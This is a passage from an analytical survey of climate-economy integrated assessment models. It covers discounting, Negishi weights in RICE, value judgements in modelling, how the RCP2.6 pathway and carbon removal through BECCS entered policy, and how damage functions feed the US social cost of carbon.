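The direction of the effect is well supported, since both the simple model and WITCH produce it. Its size depends heavily on how much carbon removal the modellers allow. Each extra percentage point on the discount rate adds 11.7 points of overshoot when both methods are available, 5.7 points with BECCS alone and 1.6 points with neither. Published scenarios from five other models with budgets near 1,000 billion tonnes overshot by about 14% on average, far below the 46% in WITCH, so the figures in the table are probably high.

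Process-based models commonly use rates of 5% to 6%, in line with market interest rates. This is reasonable for simulating how companies choose between a gas plant and a wind farm, because companies face market rates. Emmerling and colleagues argue for a lower rate, partly for consistency. In cost-benefit models, limits such as 2°C are usually worth their cost only at low discount rates, so a modeller who accepts the limit and then plans the route at 5% is valuing the future in two different ways. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government might adopt 2°C as a precaution against catastrophe, without any view about ρ. Some economists have proposed separate rates for simulating investment and for judging policy, which would resolve much of the conflict, but in practice IAMs use a single rate for both.

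### How Negishi weights work

DICE has one region, so it cannot favour one part of the world over another. Its regional version, RICE, has 12. The same η that makes a dollar worth less to richer future people also makes it worth less to people in richer countries. If the solver added up everyone's utility, it could raise the total by moving income from the United States to Africa, and would keep doing so until incomes were equal. Modellers regarded this as a fault, and one group that Stanton quotes wrote that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

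Their solution uses a theorem that the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960. It holds that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, provided that each person's weight is the inverse of the value to them of an extra dollar:

α = 1 ÷ u′(c)

Here α is the weight, c is consumption per person, and u′(c) is the utility that one more dollar adds. If two regions consume $50,000 and $2,000 per person and utility is the logarithm of consumption (the case where η is 1), an extra dollar adds 1/50,000 of a unit of utility in the rich region and 1/2,000 in the poor one. The weights are the inverses, 50,000 and 2,000, or 25 to 1. Multiplying each region's added utility by its weight gives 1, so moving a dollar from one region to the other doesn't raise the total that the solver maximizes.

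A dollar now counts equally in either region, but a person's utility counts for more in the rich one. Halving a person's consumption causes the same loss of utility in either region, yet the weighted total falls 25 times as much when that person is rich. A higher η widens the gap. At 1.5, the value in RICE, the same two regions would have weights of 125 to 1. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, reports that the American weight in RICE is about 70 times the African one in 2025.

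To find Negishi weights, modellers first run the model without them and without transfers between regions. They then calculate the inverse of each region's marginal utility, insert these numbers as fixed weights and run the model again. In RICE they do this separately for every period, which also produces the same carbon price in all regions. Lang lists MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as other models that use Negishi weights.

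### Stanton's criticism and the defence

Stanton's main criticism is that modellers apply the principle that a dollar means less to the rich only where it is convenient. They apply it when comparing the present with a richer future. This favours the present generation, which would have to pay for cutting emissions. They cancel it when comparing a rich region with a poor one, where it would call for redistribution.

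Stanton also criticises how modellers explain the weights. Model descriptions tend to present them as a way of "equalizing the shadow price of capital". Readers without training in economics cannot tell from this phrase that the weights have ethical implications, so most users are unlikely to know that a policy is optimal only if one assumes income cannot be redistributed. She would accept the weights if modellers explained their effect, and she suggests publishing results both with and without them.

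Defenders reply that the weights describe markets and do not rank people. Nordhaus has written that optimisation can be read as a way to simulate competitive markets or as a way to compare policies by their effect on welfare. In a passage that Lang quotes, he says that if the existing distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". On the first reading, a Negishi-weighted run shows what markets would do if a carbon price made everyone pay for the damage they cause and nobody redistributed income.

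This position is coherent, but it limits what modellers can do with the result. As Lang notes, anyone who moves from the description to a recommendation needs a separate ethical reason for accepting the weights, and terms such as "optimal" make that move easy to overlook. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, goes further and calls welfare economics "in effect applied ethics". He observes that some economists believe their discipline is independent of ethics, and he thinks their reactions to the *Stern Review* revealed this belief.

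Defenders also say that the weights rule out transfers that nobody expects to happen. Stanton answers that foreign aid is already a modest form of redistribution, and that IAMs regularly recommend emission cuts beyond the reach of current technology, so it is inconsistent to insist on realism about transfers. The weights are also unnecessary if their only purpose is to exclude transfers, because a modeller can add a constraint that no money may cross borders and still count everyone's welfare equally.

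Adding up dollars instead of utility also involves a value judgement. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis in unadjusted dollars is equivalent to using Negishi weights. The usual justification for cost-benefit analysis is that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Within one country, taxes and benefits may provide some of that compensation, but no such system would compensate people in Niger for deaths that American emissions cause decades from now.

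Bressler and Heal also describe a 1995 draft IPCC chapter that valued deaths in rich countries at ten times those in poor ones. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the summary that governments approved implicitly rejected the valuation. The dispute over this easily understood number reached ministers quickly, while regional weights with a larger ratio remained a subject for specialists.

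### Running RICE with equal weights

In theory, Negishi weights do not necessarily make climate policy weaker, even though they give less weight to the people whom climate change will hurt most. Poor people suffer more from each dollar of climate damage, but also from each dollar they spend on cutting emissions, and equal weights give both more importance than Negishi weights do.

In the two-region example, switching from dollars to utility can make a policy pass or fail. Suppose that each region has one person, and that a higher carbon price would cost the rich person $100 and the poor person $5 while sparing them $90 and $10 of damage. The policy fails when measured in dollars, because it costs $105 and saves $100, but it passes when measured in utility, because the poor person's gain of $5 matters far more than the rich person's loss of $10. If the costs were instead $90 for the rich person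 and $10 for the poor person, and the savings $100 and $5, the policy would pass in dollars and fail in utility.

Lang derives the general condition for a rich North (N) and a poor South (S) that share one carbon price. Equal weights produce a higher price than Negishi weights if and only if

D′(S) ÷ D′(N) > C″(N) ÷ C″(S)

The left side is the damage that cutting one more tonne prevents in the South, divided by the damage it prevents in the North. C″ is the steepness of a region's cost curve. A region with a steep curve makes few additional cuts when the price rises and so pays little more. The right side is therefore the South's extra cost divided by the North's. Equal weights raise the price when the South gains more than it pays at the margin. In Lang's illustrative calculations, the price under equal weights ranges from 0.64 to 1.57 times the Negishi price, depending on these ratios and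 on η.

Lang also interprets the weights as votes. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of the global prices that the regions prefer, with one vote per dollar of income. The equal-weight price is approximately the average with one vote per person. Equal weights therefore raise the price only if poor regions prefer a higher price than rich regions do.

To find out which case applies, Lang reran RICE in three ways, all without international transfers. The first kept the Negishi weights. The other two used equal weights, one with a uniform carbon price and one with prices that could differ by region. The table gives the results for Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% and Stern's 0.1%, with η at 1.5 throughout.

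| Run of RICE | ρ | Carbon price in 2025, per tonne | Total emissions compared with Negishi run | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 1.5% | $25 | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, uniform price | 1.5% | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 1.5% | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) | 21% lower | 2.60°C |
| Negishi weights | 0.1% | $100 | – | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, uniform price | 0.1% | $121 | 13% lower | 1.73°C |
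| Equal weights, regional prices | 0.1% | $23 (Africa) to over $600 (EU and Japan) | 27% lower | 1.59°C |

With the higher ρ, equal weights raise the uniform carbon price by about 15%, a fairly small change that lowers peak warming by less than a tenth of a degree. Letting prices differ between regions has a much larger effect, because rich regions then cut emissions far more while the poorest cut less. Lowering ρ matters more than either change. It reduces peak warming by more than a degree in every version of the model, so the longer public argument about discounting was justified.

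Regional carbon prices break the least-cost rule that most process-based scenarios follow, because a uniform price would achieve the same total emissions cut for fewer dollars. Lang argues that regional prices achieve the cut with the smallest loss of welfare, as long as nobody compensates the poor. Lang accepts that factories might move to countries with low prices, but thinks that border charges and binding emission targets could prevent this.

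The finding that equality calls for a higher uniform carbon price depends on the damage estimates for one region, Africa, in one model, RICE. Africa has the largest damages relative to its income in RICE, and it would prefer a world carbon price of $64 in 2025, compared with $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. When Lang gave Africa the American damage function, peak warming returned to 3.00°C, the same as under Negishi weights.

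RICE also treats everyone within a region as having the same income. Dennig and colleagues divided each region into five income groups, kept Nordhaus's ρ and η, and varied how the groups shared the damage. In their example, one group earns $4,000, another earns $40,000, and together they lose $2,200. The poorer group loses $200 if damage is proportional to income, but $2,000, half of its income, if damage is inversely proportional to income.

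When damage was proportional to income, dividing the regions hardly changed the optimal carbon price. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the price rose to about the level that RICE gives under Stern's discounting. Dennig and colleagues cite limited evidence that the poor lose a larger share of their income. The inverse case is probably extreme, though, and one estimate for tropical storms falls between proportional damage and equal losses in dollars. Still, the seemingly technical decision to use regional averages could matter as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

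### Can modellers leave values to others?

A natural response is that modellers should supply the facts and let governments supply the values. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal. The best-known argument against it concerns inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. The American philosopher Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has four steps:

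1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. Scientists must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.

Rudner's example was that people rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

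Critics have mostly attacked the first step. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and held that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted that the probability is 80%. Abstaining is even harder for modellers, because a solver needs a definite number or distribution in every equation.

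Few people dispute the second step, and the third follows from the first two. One could object to the fourth by proposing that scientists apply a fixed standard, such as 95% confidence, whatever the stakes. This would usefully stop individual scientists from adjusting the threshold to suit their politics. But the standard itself favours one kind of error over another, because a strict test for harm produces fewer false alarms and misses more real dangers.

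Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) from the final conclusion to the choices that precede it. In one of her cases, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous and supports stricter rules. Africa's damage function in RICE raises a similar problem. Setting it too low gives Africans too little protection, and setting it too high makes people everywhere pay too much for energy.

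A modeller who chooses ρ makes an ethical choice directly, because no evidence could show that 0.1% is the true rate at which to discount future people's welfare. The argument from inductive risk therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with hiding a value for ρ, but it matters for the rest of the model. Even if a parliament set ρ, η and the regional weights, modellers would still have to decide how much evidence to require for a damage estimate or a technology cost.

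Gregor Betz defends the ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists can be useful to governments without asserting unqualified hypotheses. They can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from certain assumptions. With enough hedging, such a claim becomes as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on without considering the consequences of being wrong, and the fourth step of Rudner's argument no longer applies.

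Betz's proposal works rather well for the choices in this section. Lang's results have the form Betz recommends, because someone who rejects Nordhaus's ρ can still accept that RICE gives a price of $25 with that value and $100 with Stern's. Emmerling and colleagues' results can be read the same way, as could the paired runs that Stanton asked for.

Stating conditions works less well for a whole model. Emmerling and colleagues needed 168 runs to vary three inputs, while everything else in WITCH stayed fixed. A modeller has to choose a few conditions to vary, and evidence alone does not determine which ones matter to the people affected. Modellers also cannot state a condition they have not noticed. For example, Dennig and colleagues wrote that published cost-benefit studies had looked at inequality between regions but, to their knowledge, never within them.

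Users can also drop the conditions, as researchers did when they treated one scenario, IS92a, as the expected future. Betz could fairly answer that this is the users' mistake, and that conditional results are still true when the list of them is incomplete. But a government that receives only runs with a 5% discount rate and Negishi weights cannot work out from them what to do if it values future or poorer people more highly.

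## How negative emissions moved from model results into climate policy

Most published scenarios that meet the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement involve removing very large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Carton (2019), in *"Fixing" Climate Change by Mortgaging the Future*, puts the amount at 400 to 1,000 billion tonnes over this century, which is 20% to 50% of all the greenhouse gases people emitted in the past 200 years. The most common method in the models is BECCS (bioenergy with carbon capture and storage). It involves burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which lowers the amount in the air because the plants absorbed that carbon as they grew. BECCS had been in the scenarios for over a decade by 2019, when Carton called it commercially unproven.

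### Why a least-cost model selects BECCS

In a model, a power station with BECCS earns income from selling energy and from the carbon price it receives for every tonne of carbon dioxide it buries. New forests and machines that filter the air also remove carbon dioxide, but they supply no energy.

Removal is also appealing because it can happen later. If the carbon budget applies only to the century as a whole, the solver can overshoot it and remove the excess later, which discounting makes look cheap. The model runs in *RCP2.6* (van Vuuren, Stehfest and colleagues, 2011) used a discount rate of 5%, at which removing a tonne for $200 in 2080 counts as only $17 in 2030. In the simplest case, a solver will therefore postpone any 2030 cut that costs more than $17 a tonne, as long as removal will be available later. At a discount rate of 2%, the threshold would be $74, which helps explain why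 Emmerling and colleagues found less overshoot at lower rates.

Removal also limits how high the carbon price can rise. Some emissions, such as those from aircraft, are very expensive to eliminate. If a company can remove a tonne for $200, nobody in the model has to pay $1,000 to avoid one, and the price stays near $200 until land or storage runs short. Economists call such a technology a backstop. In *The politics of anticipation*, Beck and Mahony (2018) attribute IAMs' use of BECCS to backstops and to Hotelling's rule, under which the carbon price rises every year at the discount rate.

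Hotelling's rule applies to a stock that can only shrink, but people can refill a carbon budget by removing carbon from the atmosphere. Many modelling teams nevertheless let the carbon price rise exponentially until 2100, long after emissions had reached net zero. Researchers later tested the effect of the exponential price in REMIND, using a budget of 1,070 billion tonnes from 2018. On the cheapest path that never exceeded this budget, the carbon price dropped after net zero and then returned to a similar level by 2100. With an exponential price, removal in 2100 was about twice as high as on that path.

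The extra removal was expensive and unnecessary for meeting the target. Among the runs that stayed within the budget throughout, the exponential price reduced consumption by 1.06%, compared with 0.85% on the cheapest path. In a run that could overshoot the budget, the loss of consumption was only 0.66%. So part of the removal in published scenarios came from a pricing convention, but overshoot is still the cheaper choice in such a model unless the modellers forbid it.

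### The choice of RCP2.6

BECCS became part of the standard climate scenarios through the selection of the RCPs. In September 2007, over 130 researchers, officials and other users of scenarios met at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to discuss the RCPs. For the lowest pathway, the IAMC's background paper proposed an IMAGE run that reached 2.9 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. Many participants preferred another, which reached 2.6 watts.

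No other team had reproduced the 2.6 run with a comparable model. Weyant, Azar and colleagues (2009) write in *Report of 2.6 Versus 2.9 Watts/m2 RCPP Evaluation Panel* that the IMAGE team itself warned against giving the run to climate modellers before a review. The team wanted to check it against new research on greenhouse gas emissions caused by bioenergy crops, and against the unexpectedly fast growth of emissions in Asia.

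Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare argued for the 2.6 run in a note to the meeting. IPCC (2008) reprints the note with the names of 26 supporters. The IPCC had asked for pathways compatible with the full range of published scenarios, and the 2.6 run was among the lowest. It was also closer than the 2.9 run to what politicians were discussing. G8 leaders had referred to at least halving world emissions by 2050, and the 2.6 run cut them by 50% from 1990 levels, compared with only 35% in the 2.9 run. Meinshausen and Hare argued that leaving out the lower range "could be considered policy-prescriptive in itself", because scientists would be deciding for politicians which futures were feasible.

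The IAMC had reasonable arguments for the 2.9 run. Other models had already produced similar results, and both runs had at least a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Climate modellers expected the two to be almost indistinguishable in their simulations, although Meinshausen and Hare replied that only the 2.6 run could be used to study falling temperatures. The choice mattered more for energy policy, since later work showed that models could reach 2.9 watts per square metre without BECCS but needed it to reach 2.6.

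The meeting chose 2.6 provided that an expert panel found it robust, with 2.9 as the fallback. The IAMC appointed six panel members, and the IPCC had it add two more from developing countries. The panel included the IAMC's three founders, Weyant, Nakicenovic and Kainuma, as well as Gary Yohe, who had signed the note in favour of 2.6. They were well qualified but were largely checking their own field's work.

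The 2.6 run could pass only if the IMAGE team fixed any technical problems and reproduced it with their latest model, and at least two other teams produced a sound scenario of the same kind. Under the instructions, all the teams had to use their standard assumptions and include bioenergy and carbon capture, which counted as standard although the technology hardly existed. They had to avoid "non-traditional assumptions" such as geoengineering, a severe economic collapse or dramatic changes in diet, including eating much less meat.

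Meanwhile, the European Commission asked the IMAGE and MESSAGE teams for scenarios with a high probability of staying below 2°C. Both teams produced scenarios that reached a radiative forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre, as did the AIM team in Japan and the MiniCAM team in the United States. The table shows what this work settled.

| Question | Who examined it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the assumptions, logic and calculations sound? | The IMAGE team, then the panel | Yes, after minor revisions |
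| Can other models reproduce the pathway? | The MESSAGE, AIM and MiniCAM teams | Yes, with BECCS |
| Can the models reach 2.6 watts without BECCS? | The IMAGE and MESSAGE teams | No |
| Will countries cooperate and accept the costs and land use? | Nobody | Open |

The replications were good evidence that the 2.6 run did not depend on a mistake or a peculiarity of IMAGE. They could not show that BECCS would work at the necessary scale, because every team had been told to include it. The teams agreed that the target was reachable, but their cost estimates differed widely. By the end of the century, the carbon price was about $300 a tonne in IMAGE and over $1,000 in MESSAGE. MESSAGE reached the target from a baseline with moderate emissions, but not from one with high energy demand and heavy use of fossil fuels.

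### Warnings that came with the approval

In March 2009 the panel unanimously recommended the 2.6 scenario, but only if it came with a full account of the challenges. Countries would have to cooperate almost completely. Renewables, nuclear power, energy efficiency and carbon capture would all have to be technically feasible and politically acceptable within a decade or two. Weyant and the other members wrote that the cost "might become unacceptable" if even one of these requirements was not met.

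The panel also distinguished two kinds of feasibility. A pathway is "technologically sound" if existing or expected technology could achieve it, assuming everyone uses it efficiently. It is "contextually sound" if societies and governments could actually carry it out. The panel raised questions about contextual soundness without reaching a verdict. Its members asked who would finance the technology in poor countries, and whether energy crops would take so much farmland there that they would do more harm than the climate change they were meant to limit.

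In April, Moss and Elgizouli (2009), the co-chairs of the steering committee for the 2007 meeting, reported the outcome to the IPCC in *Report from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium Expert Group regarding RCP3-PD*. They confirmed the selection of the 2.6 pathway because it was technically sound and other models had replicated it, but added that the committee made "no judgment regarding other conclusions or observations" of the panel. The committee accepted the pathway without endorsing the panel's warnings, although the panel's full report was public.

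The modellers were also open about the difficulties. Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that RCP2.6 required the world to reduce emissions per unit of output by 5% to 6% a year, compared with 1% to 2% in the past. In the scenario, by 2100 people would be removing about 3.7 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than they emitted. This would have been clear to an expert who read the paper, but not to someone who knew only the label RCP2.6.

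### Assumptions about solar power

The amount of BECCS a model selects also depends on its assumptions about the alternatives. In RCP2.6, wind and solar power grow only slightly in absolute terms. Van Vuuren and colleagues say this is because other options such as carbon capture were cheaper in the model, the output of wind and solar varies with the weather, and electricity supplied only part of total energy use. If modellers set the future cost of solar power too high, a solver will instead select technologies that look cheaper, including ones that nobody has built at scale.

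The review panel was also cautious about renewables. Wind, solar and modern bioenergy each had less than 1% of the market in 2009. The panel wrote that a tenfold increase in their capacity within a decade "seems unlikely", and that even this would bring their share to only 10%. Solar power has since become far cheaper and spread around the world, while BECCS is still limited to a few plants.

This contrast is partly hindsight, because the panel also had doubts about bioenergy and named BECCS as a condition that might fail. But a sceptical modeller could easily lower the growth of solar power, since slow growth looked realistic, whereas a 2.6 scenario could not reach its target without rapid growth of BECCS.

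### From the fifth report to net-zero targets

Climate modellers used RCP2.6 in their simulations for the IPCC's fifth assessment report, published in 2013 and 2014, and IAM teams supplied many more scenarios with negative emissions. Writing for the Oxford Martin School after the Paris Agreement, Tim Kruger, Oliver Geden and Steve Rayner said most 2°C pathways and all 1.5°C pathways required massive deployment of BECCS. They estimated that it would have to remove a total of 600 to 800 billion tonnes of CO2, equal to 15 to 20 years of emissions at then-current rates. They could find "but a few, small, examples" of the complete process in operation.

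Carton cites estimates that BECCS on the modelled scale would take up 7% to 25% of the world's agricultural land. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council, which advises European Union institutions, concluded that negative emissions technologies had "limited realistic potential" and advised against basing the Union's long-term energy scenarios on them.

The Paris Agreement commits countries to hold warming "well below 2 °C" and to balance emissions with removals by "sinks" such as forests. It does not mention bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Kruger and his co-authors thought negotiators had avoided the subject of negative emissions because it was too contentious. The goal of a balance still made some removal necessary, because emissions from farming and industry do not fall to zero in any of the models.

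Governments then turned the global balance into national targets. By 2021, China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea had all announced dates for net-zero emissions. Modellers found these dates broadly consistent with the pace of their own scenarios. A net-zero target allows a country to keep emitting if it removes an equal amount, but the target alone does not determine how much it will remove, so two countries with the same date could be planning very different emissions cuts.

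### Did the pathways help create the policy?

Beck and Mahony argue that the IPCC's pathways have a "world-making" power. In their account, RCP2.6 appeared to show that 2°C was still feasible, which helped to justify the Paris goal and turned BECCS from a speculative idea into a policy option. In *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, Beck and Oomen (2021) call the IPCC a "corridor maker" because it narrowed the debate to futures that seemed technically feasible and cost-efficient.

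The order of events rules out the simplest version of this argument. The European Union reaffirmed 2°C as its official goal in 2005, two years before the Noordwijkerhout meeting, and supporters of the 2.6 run cited that goal as a reason to include it. So the target influenced the choice of pathway before the pathway could influence any agreement. This fits the mutual adjustment between modellers and policymakers that van Beek and colleagues describe for 1.5°C.

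RCP2.6 could plausibly have kept the target credible until 2015, but it is hard to say how much difference the pathway made. If the panel had rejected it, the fallback pathway would also have offered at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, without BECCS. Beck and Mahony reviewed published research and did not test what negotiators would have agreed without RCP2.6. They acknowledge that the link between pathways and political choices "is rarely understood and requires further exploration".

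There is better evidence that the models influenced which options people considered. The replication instructions show that the modelling included bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and excluded large changes in diet. Hundreds of later studies used the resulting pathway as a shared input. This does not prove that any government adopted a policy because of the models, but it shows how a modelling convention could draw governments' attention to one option and keep them from considering another.

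### Does the promise of removal delay cuts?

In the best-known warning, *The trouble with negative emissions*, the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (2016) argued that if the world relies on carbon removal and the technology fails, society will be locked into high temperatures. They described negative emissions as "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" rather than an insurance policy (quoted in Magill 2016). They also called reliance on removal a moral hazard, meaning that the prospect of a later remedy encourages people to take more risk now. They recommended planning emission cuts on the assumption that removal will not work at scale.

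Geoengineering Monitor's *The promise of negative emissions* summarises a reply to the journal in which other researchers compared carbon removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if the rescue may fail. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because a future invention might save them. The analogies address different decisions, since one can support developing removal technology and still refuse to count on it when setting this decade's emission targets.

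The argument about risk is that a plan that needs 600 billion tonnes of removal fails if the removal does not happen. This holds whether or not the promise of removal has already changed anyone's behaviour. The claim about moral hazard depends on such a change, and the evidence for it is weaker.

The delay is well established in the models. Nine teams ran matching scenarios with and without a strict budget and found that allowing overshoot postponed net zero by 5 to 15 years and raised peak warming by 0.08°C to 0.16°C. But these results come from a solver that treats future removal as certain. Governments have many other reasons to delay, including the cost of cuts and opposition from industry, and most were slow to act long before BECCS appeared in scenarios.

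In 2016 Anderson and Peters themselves found the "almost complete absence" of negative emissions from climate policy discussions disturbing. This complicates the claim, because if politicians were hardly discussing removal, few of them can have been deliberately substituting it for emission cuts. The effect could still have been indirect. A minister who hears that 2°C remains feasible, and does not know that this assumes BECCS, may feel less pressure to act.

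Carton thinks that fossil fuel companies benefit because the prospect of removal lets existing plants and mines keep their value for longer. He supports this with a literature review and an industry example, but says only that removal "could provide a rationale" for delay. Stronger evidence would be government records showing that a near-term target was weakened because removal was expected later, or a comparison of similar countries with different expectations about removal. Moral hazard is a good reason for caution, but it has not yet been shown to have slowed progress on emissions.

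### The modellers' reply and the 2021 redesign

Modellers can fairly say they explored a question others had asked. Officials at the 2007 meeting wanted the lowest pathway, and the European Commission paid for scenarios that met its own target. Van Vuuren and colleagues described RCP2.6 as an exploration and published the conditions it required. Beck and Mahony agree that model builders know their models' shortcomings and try to explain them, but that the explanations often don't reach users.

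Kruger and his co-authors accepted that modellers should be free to explore anything, but wanted the IPCC to exclude negative emissions from its mitigation scenarios until there was evidence that they could work at a realistic scale. This would have prevented readers from mistaking an assumed technology for an available one. It would also have removed the 2.6 pathway and suggested that deep cuts in warming were impossible, when the models had shown this only under those assumptions. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* had objected on similar grounds to its exclusion of unproven technologies. Running each scenario with and without BECCS would have given governments more information than always including it or always excluding it.

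In 2021, nine modeling teams, including those behind IMAGE, MESSAGE, REMIND and WITCH, adopted a different scenario design, which some of their members had helped propose in 2019. In one set of runs, the carbon budget applied to the whole century, which permitted overshoot. In the other, emissions had to stay within the budget until they reached net zero, and no net removal was needed afterwards.

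| Result without overshoot, compared with matching runs that allowed it | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| World output in the near term | 0.5% to 4.8% lower | 0.1% to 1.6% lower |
| World output in 2100 | About 1.2% higher | About 1.2% higher |

The gain in 2100 comes from the economy no longer having to pay for ever more removal, and it excludes the benefit of avoided climate damage. Whether it outweighs the earlier loss depends on the discount rate. At rates below about 2%, most of the 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios were cheaper without overshoot. That threshold equals the median rate in Drupp's survey of experts and is far below the 5% used for RCP2.6. The preference for overshoot was therefore not a purely technical finding, since many economists would choose a rate at which it roughly disappears.

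The redesign addressed the criticism of overshoot, but the models still relied on carbon removal. When the world reached net zero in these runs, sinks were absorbing between about 5 billion and more than 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to offset emissions that the models could not eliminate cheaply. Ten billion tonnes is almost a quarter of expected global carbon dioxide emissions in 2026. Some models relied on BECCS for this removal, while others relied more on forests.

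The new design also could not make up for lost time. Even with ambitious policies from 2020, the smallest budget that any of the nine models could meet without overshoot was 400 billion tonnes. Every remaining route to 1.5°C now involves overshoot, so a government that wants to return to that limit needs net removal, however modellers define the budget.

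## How damage estimates entered regulation and bank supervision

A damage function is an equation that estimates how much economic output is lost to warming or another change in the climate. The discount rate then determines how much future losses count today. US agencies have relied on damage functions to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, and central banks have built them into the scenarios that lenders use to test their exposure to climate change.

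### What supports the damage function in DICE

The quadratic damage function in DICE-2023, Ω = 0.003467 × T², gives a loss of 3.12% of output at 3°C. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks this figure down. A synthesis of published estimates accounts for 1.62 percentage points, about half of the total. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1 point for tipping points in the climate system and, as a matter of judgement, another 0.5 points for omitted impacts and remaining uncertainty.

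Some researchers estimate climate damages by comparing incomes in warm and cool places at one moment and treating the difference as a guide to what warming will do over time. If a warm American state and a cool one have similar incomes, this method implies that temperature does little harm. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that differences between regions don't necessarily show what will happen when temperatures rise everywhere. Trade between regions reduces the effect of their disadvantages, and farming depends on soils that formed under past climates.

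Other researchers follow the same country or region through hot and cool years. This avoids comparing unlike places, but it leaves open how long a loss lasts. Suppose heat lowers a country's output by 0.2% each year. If the country recovers fully each time, its output is always 0.2% lower than it would have been. If the heat instead lowers growth and the country never catches up, the losses accumulate, and output is almost 10% lower after 50 years. Damage functions with permanent growth effects can produce such extreme results that *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) caps the benefit of warming at 500% of a country's baseline GDP.

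*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) applies eight statistical damage functions to the same climate and economic projections and still finds notable differences in the estimated losses for 2100.

The data also cannot settle the shape of the damage curve at high temperatures, because no modern economy has experienced them. An older DICE manual, quoted in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, acknowledged that the quadratic form has no sharp thresholds. Weitzman proposed a steeper function in 2012 to allow for catastrophe. It gives a loss of about 3% at 3°C, almost the same as DICE-2023, but 50% at 6°C, compared with 12.5% in DICE.

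### Pindyck's charge that the functions are arbitrary

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck made the best-known attack on these equations in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He called the models' descriptions of climate impacts "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He argued that modellers knew so little about damage that they could do little more than invent a formula and choose its coefficients. He also argued that the models provide no information about the likelihood of a catastrophe, which matters most for policy, and that their precise results give a false impression of knowledge.

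"Completely" is an overstatement for DICE-2023, because 1.62 of its 3.12 points come from published estimates. The criticism applies much better to the loss at 6°C, which depends almost entirely on the choice of exponent.

Economists who defend the models reply that refusing to estimate the damage amounts to using zero. A regulator comparing costs and benefits needs a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and a blank adds nothing to the benefits. This is a good reason to use some estimate, but it doesn't make an IAM's estimate better than one from another source.

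Pindyck did not want the social cost of carbon set at zero either. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked economists and climate scientists how likely very large economic losses were and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers implied a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more. When he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100, still well above the official US estimate at the time.

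The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether a model improves on expert opinion. Neither provides the missing observations, but critics can change one assumption in a model and see what happens, which they cannot easily do with a survey answer. An expert, however, can take account of dangers that a modeller doesn't know how to write as an equation.

### The US social cost of carbon

To calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne, analysts run a model twice, the second time with a small amount of emissions added in one year. They discount the difference in damage for each later year to the present, add up the results and divide by the number of tonnes added.

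The social cost of carbon can decide whether a regulation passes a cost-benefit test. For example, a rule might cost $300 million and avoid 10 million tonnes of emissions. At $51 per tonne, the climate benefit is $510 million and the rule passes. At $7 per tonne, the benefit is only $70 million, so the rule needs other benefits to justify it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel-economy standards for light trucks without putting a value on the carbon dioxide emissions they would avoid, because published estimates varied too widely. In 2007 a federal appeals court found this arbitrary in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, since the agency had put money values on other uncertain effects. The judges wrote that the value was "certainly not zero", though they accepted that there was a range of possible values and did not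 choose one.

The Obama administration formed an Interagency Working Group to produce a common damage estimate. In its technical support document of February 2010, the group combined DICE with two other cost-benefit IAMs, FUND and PAGE. It ran each model with five sets of assumptions about population, growth and emissions, and weighted the models equally. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the average damage estimate was $5 at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. The group added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent worse-than-expected damage.

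The average hid a large disagreement among the models. At a 3% discount rate, DICE and PAGE gave about $28 and $30 per ton of CO2, while FUND gave about $6. Equal weighting let the group avoid choosing among them, but the group had no evidence that all three were equally credible.

Later administrations changed the estimate several times. The table gives the values in government documents for a tonne emitted in 2020. These values are in dollars of different years, and inflation between 2007 and 2020 accounts for a rise of about a fifth.

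| Year of document | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage counts | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
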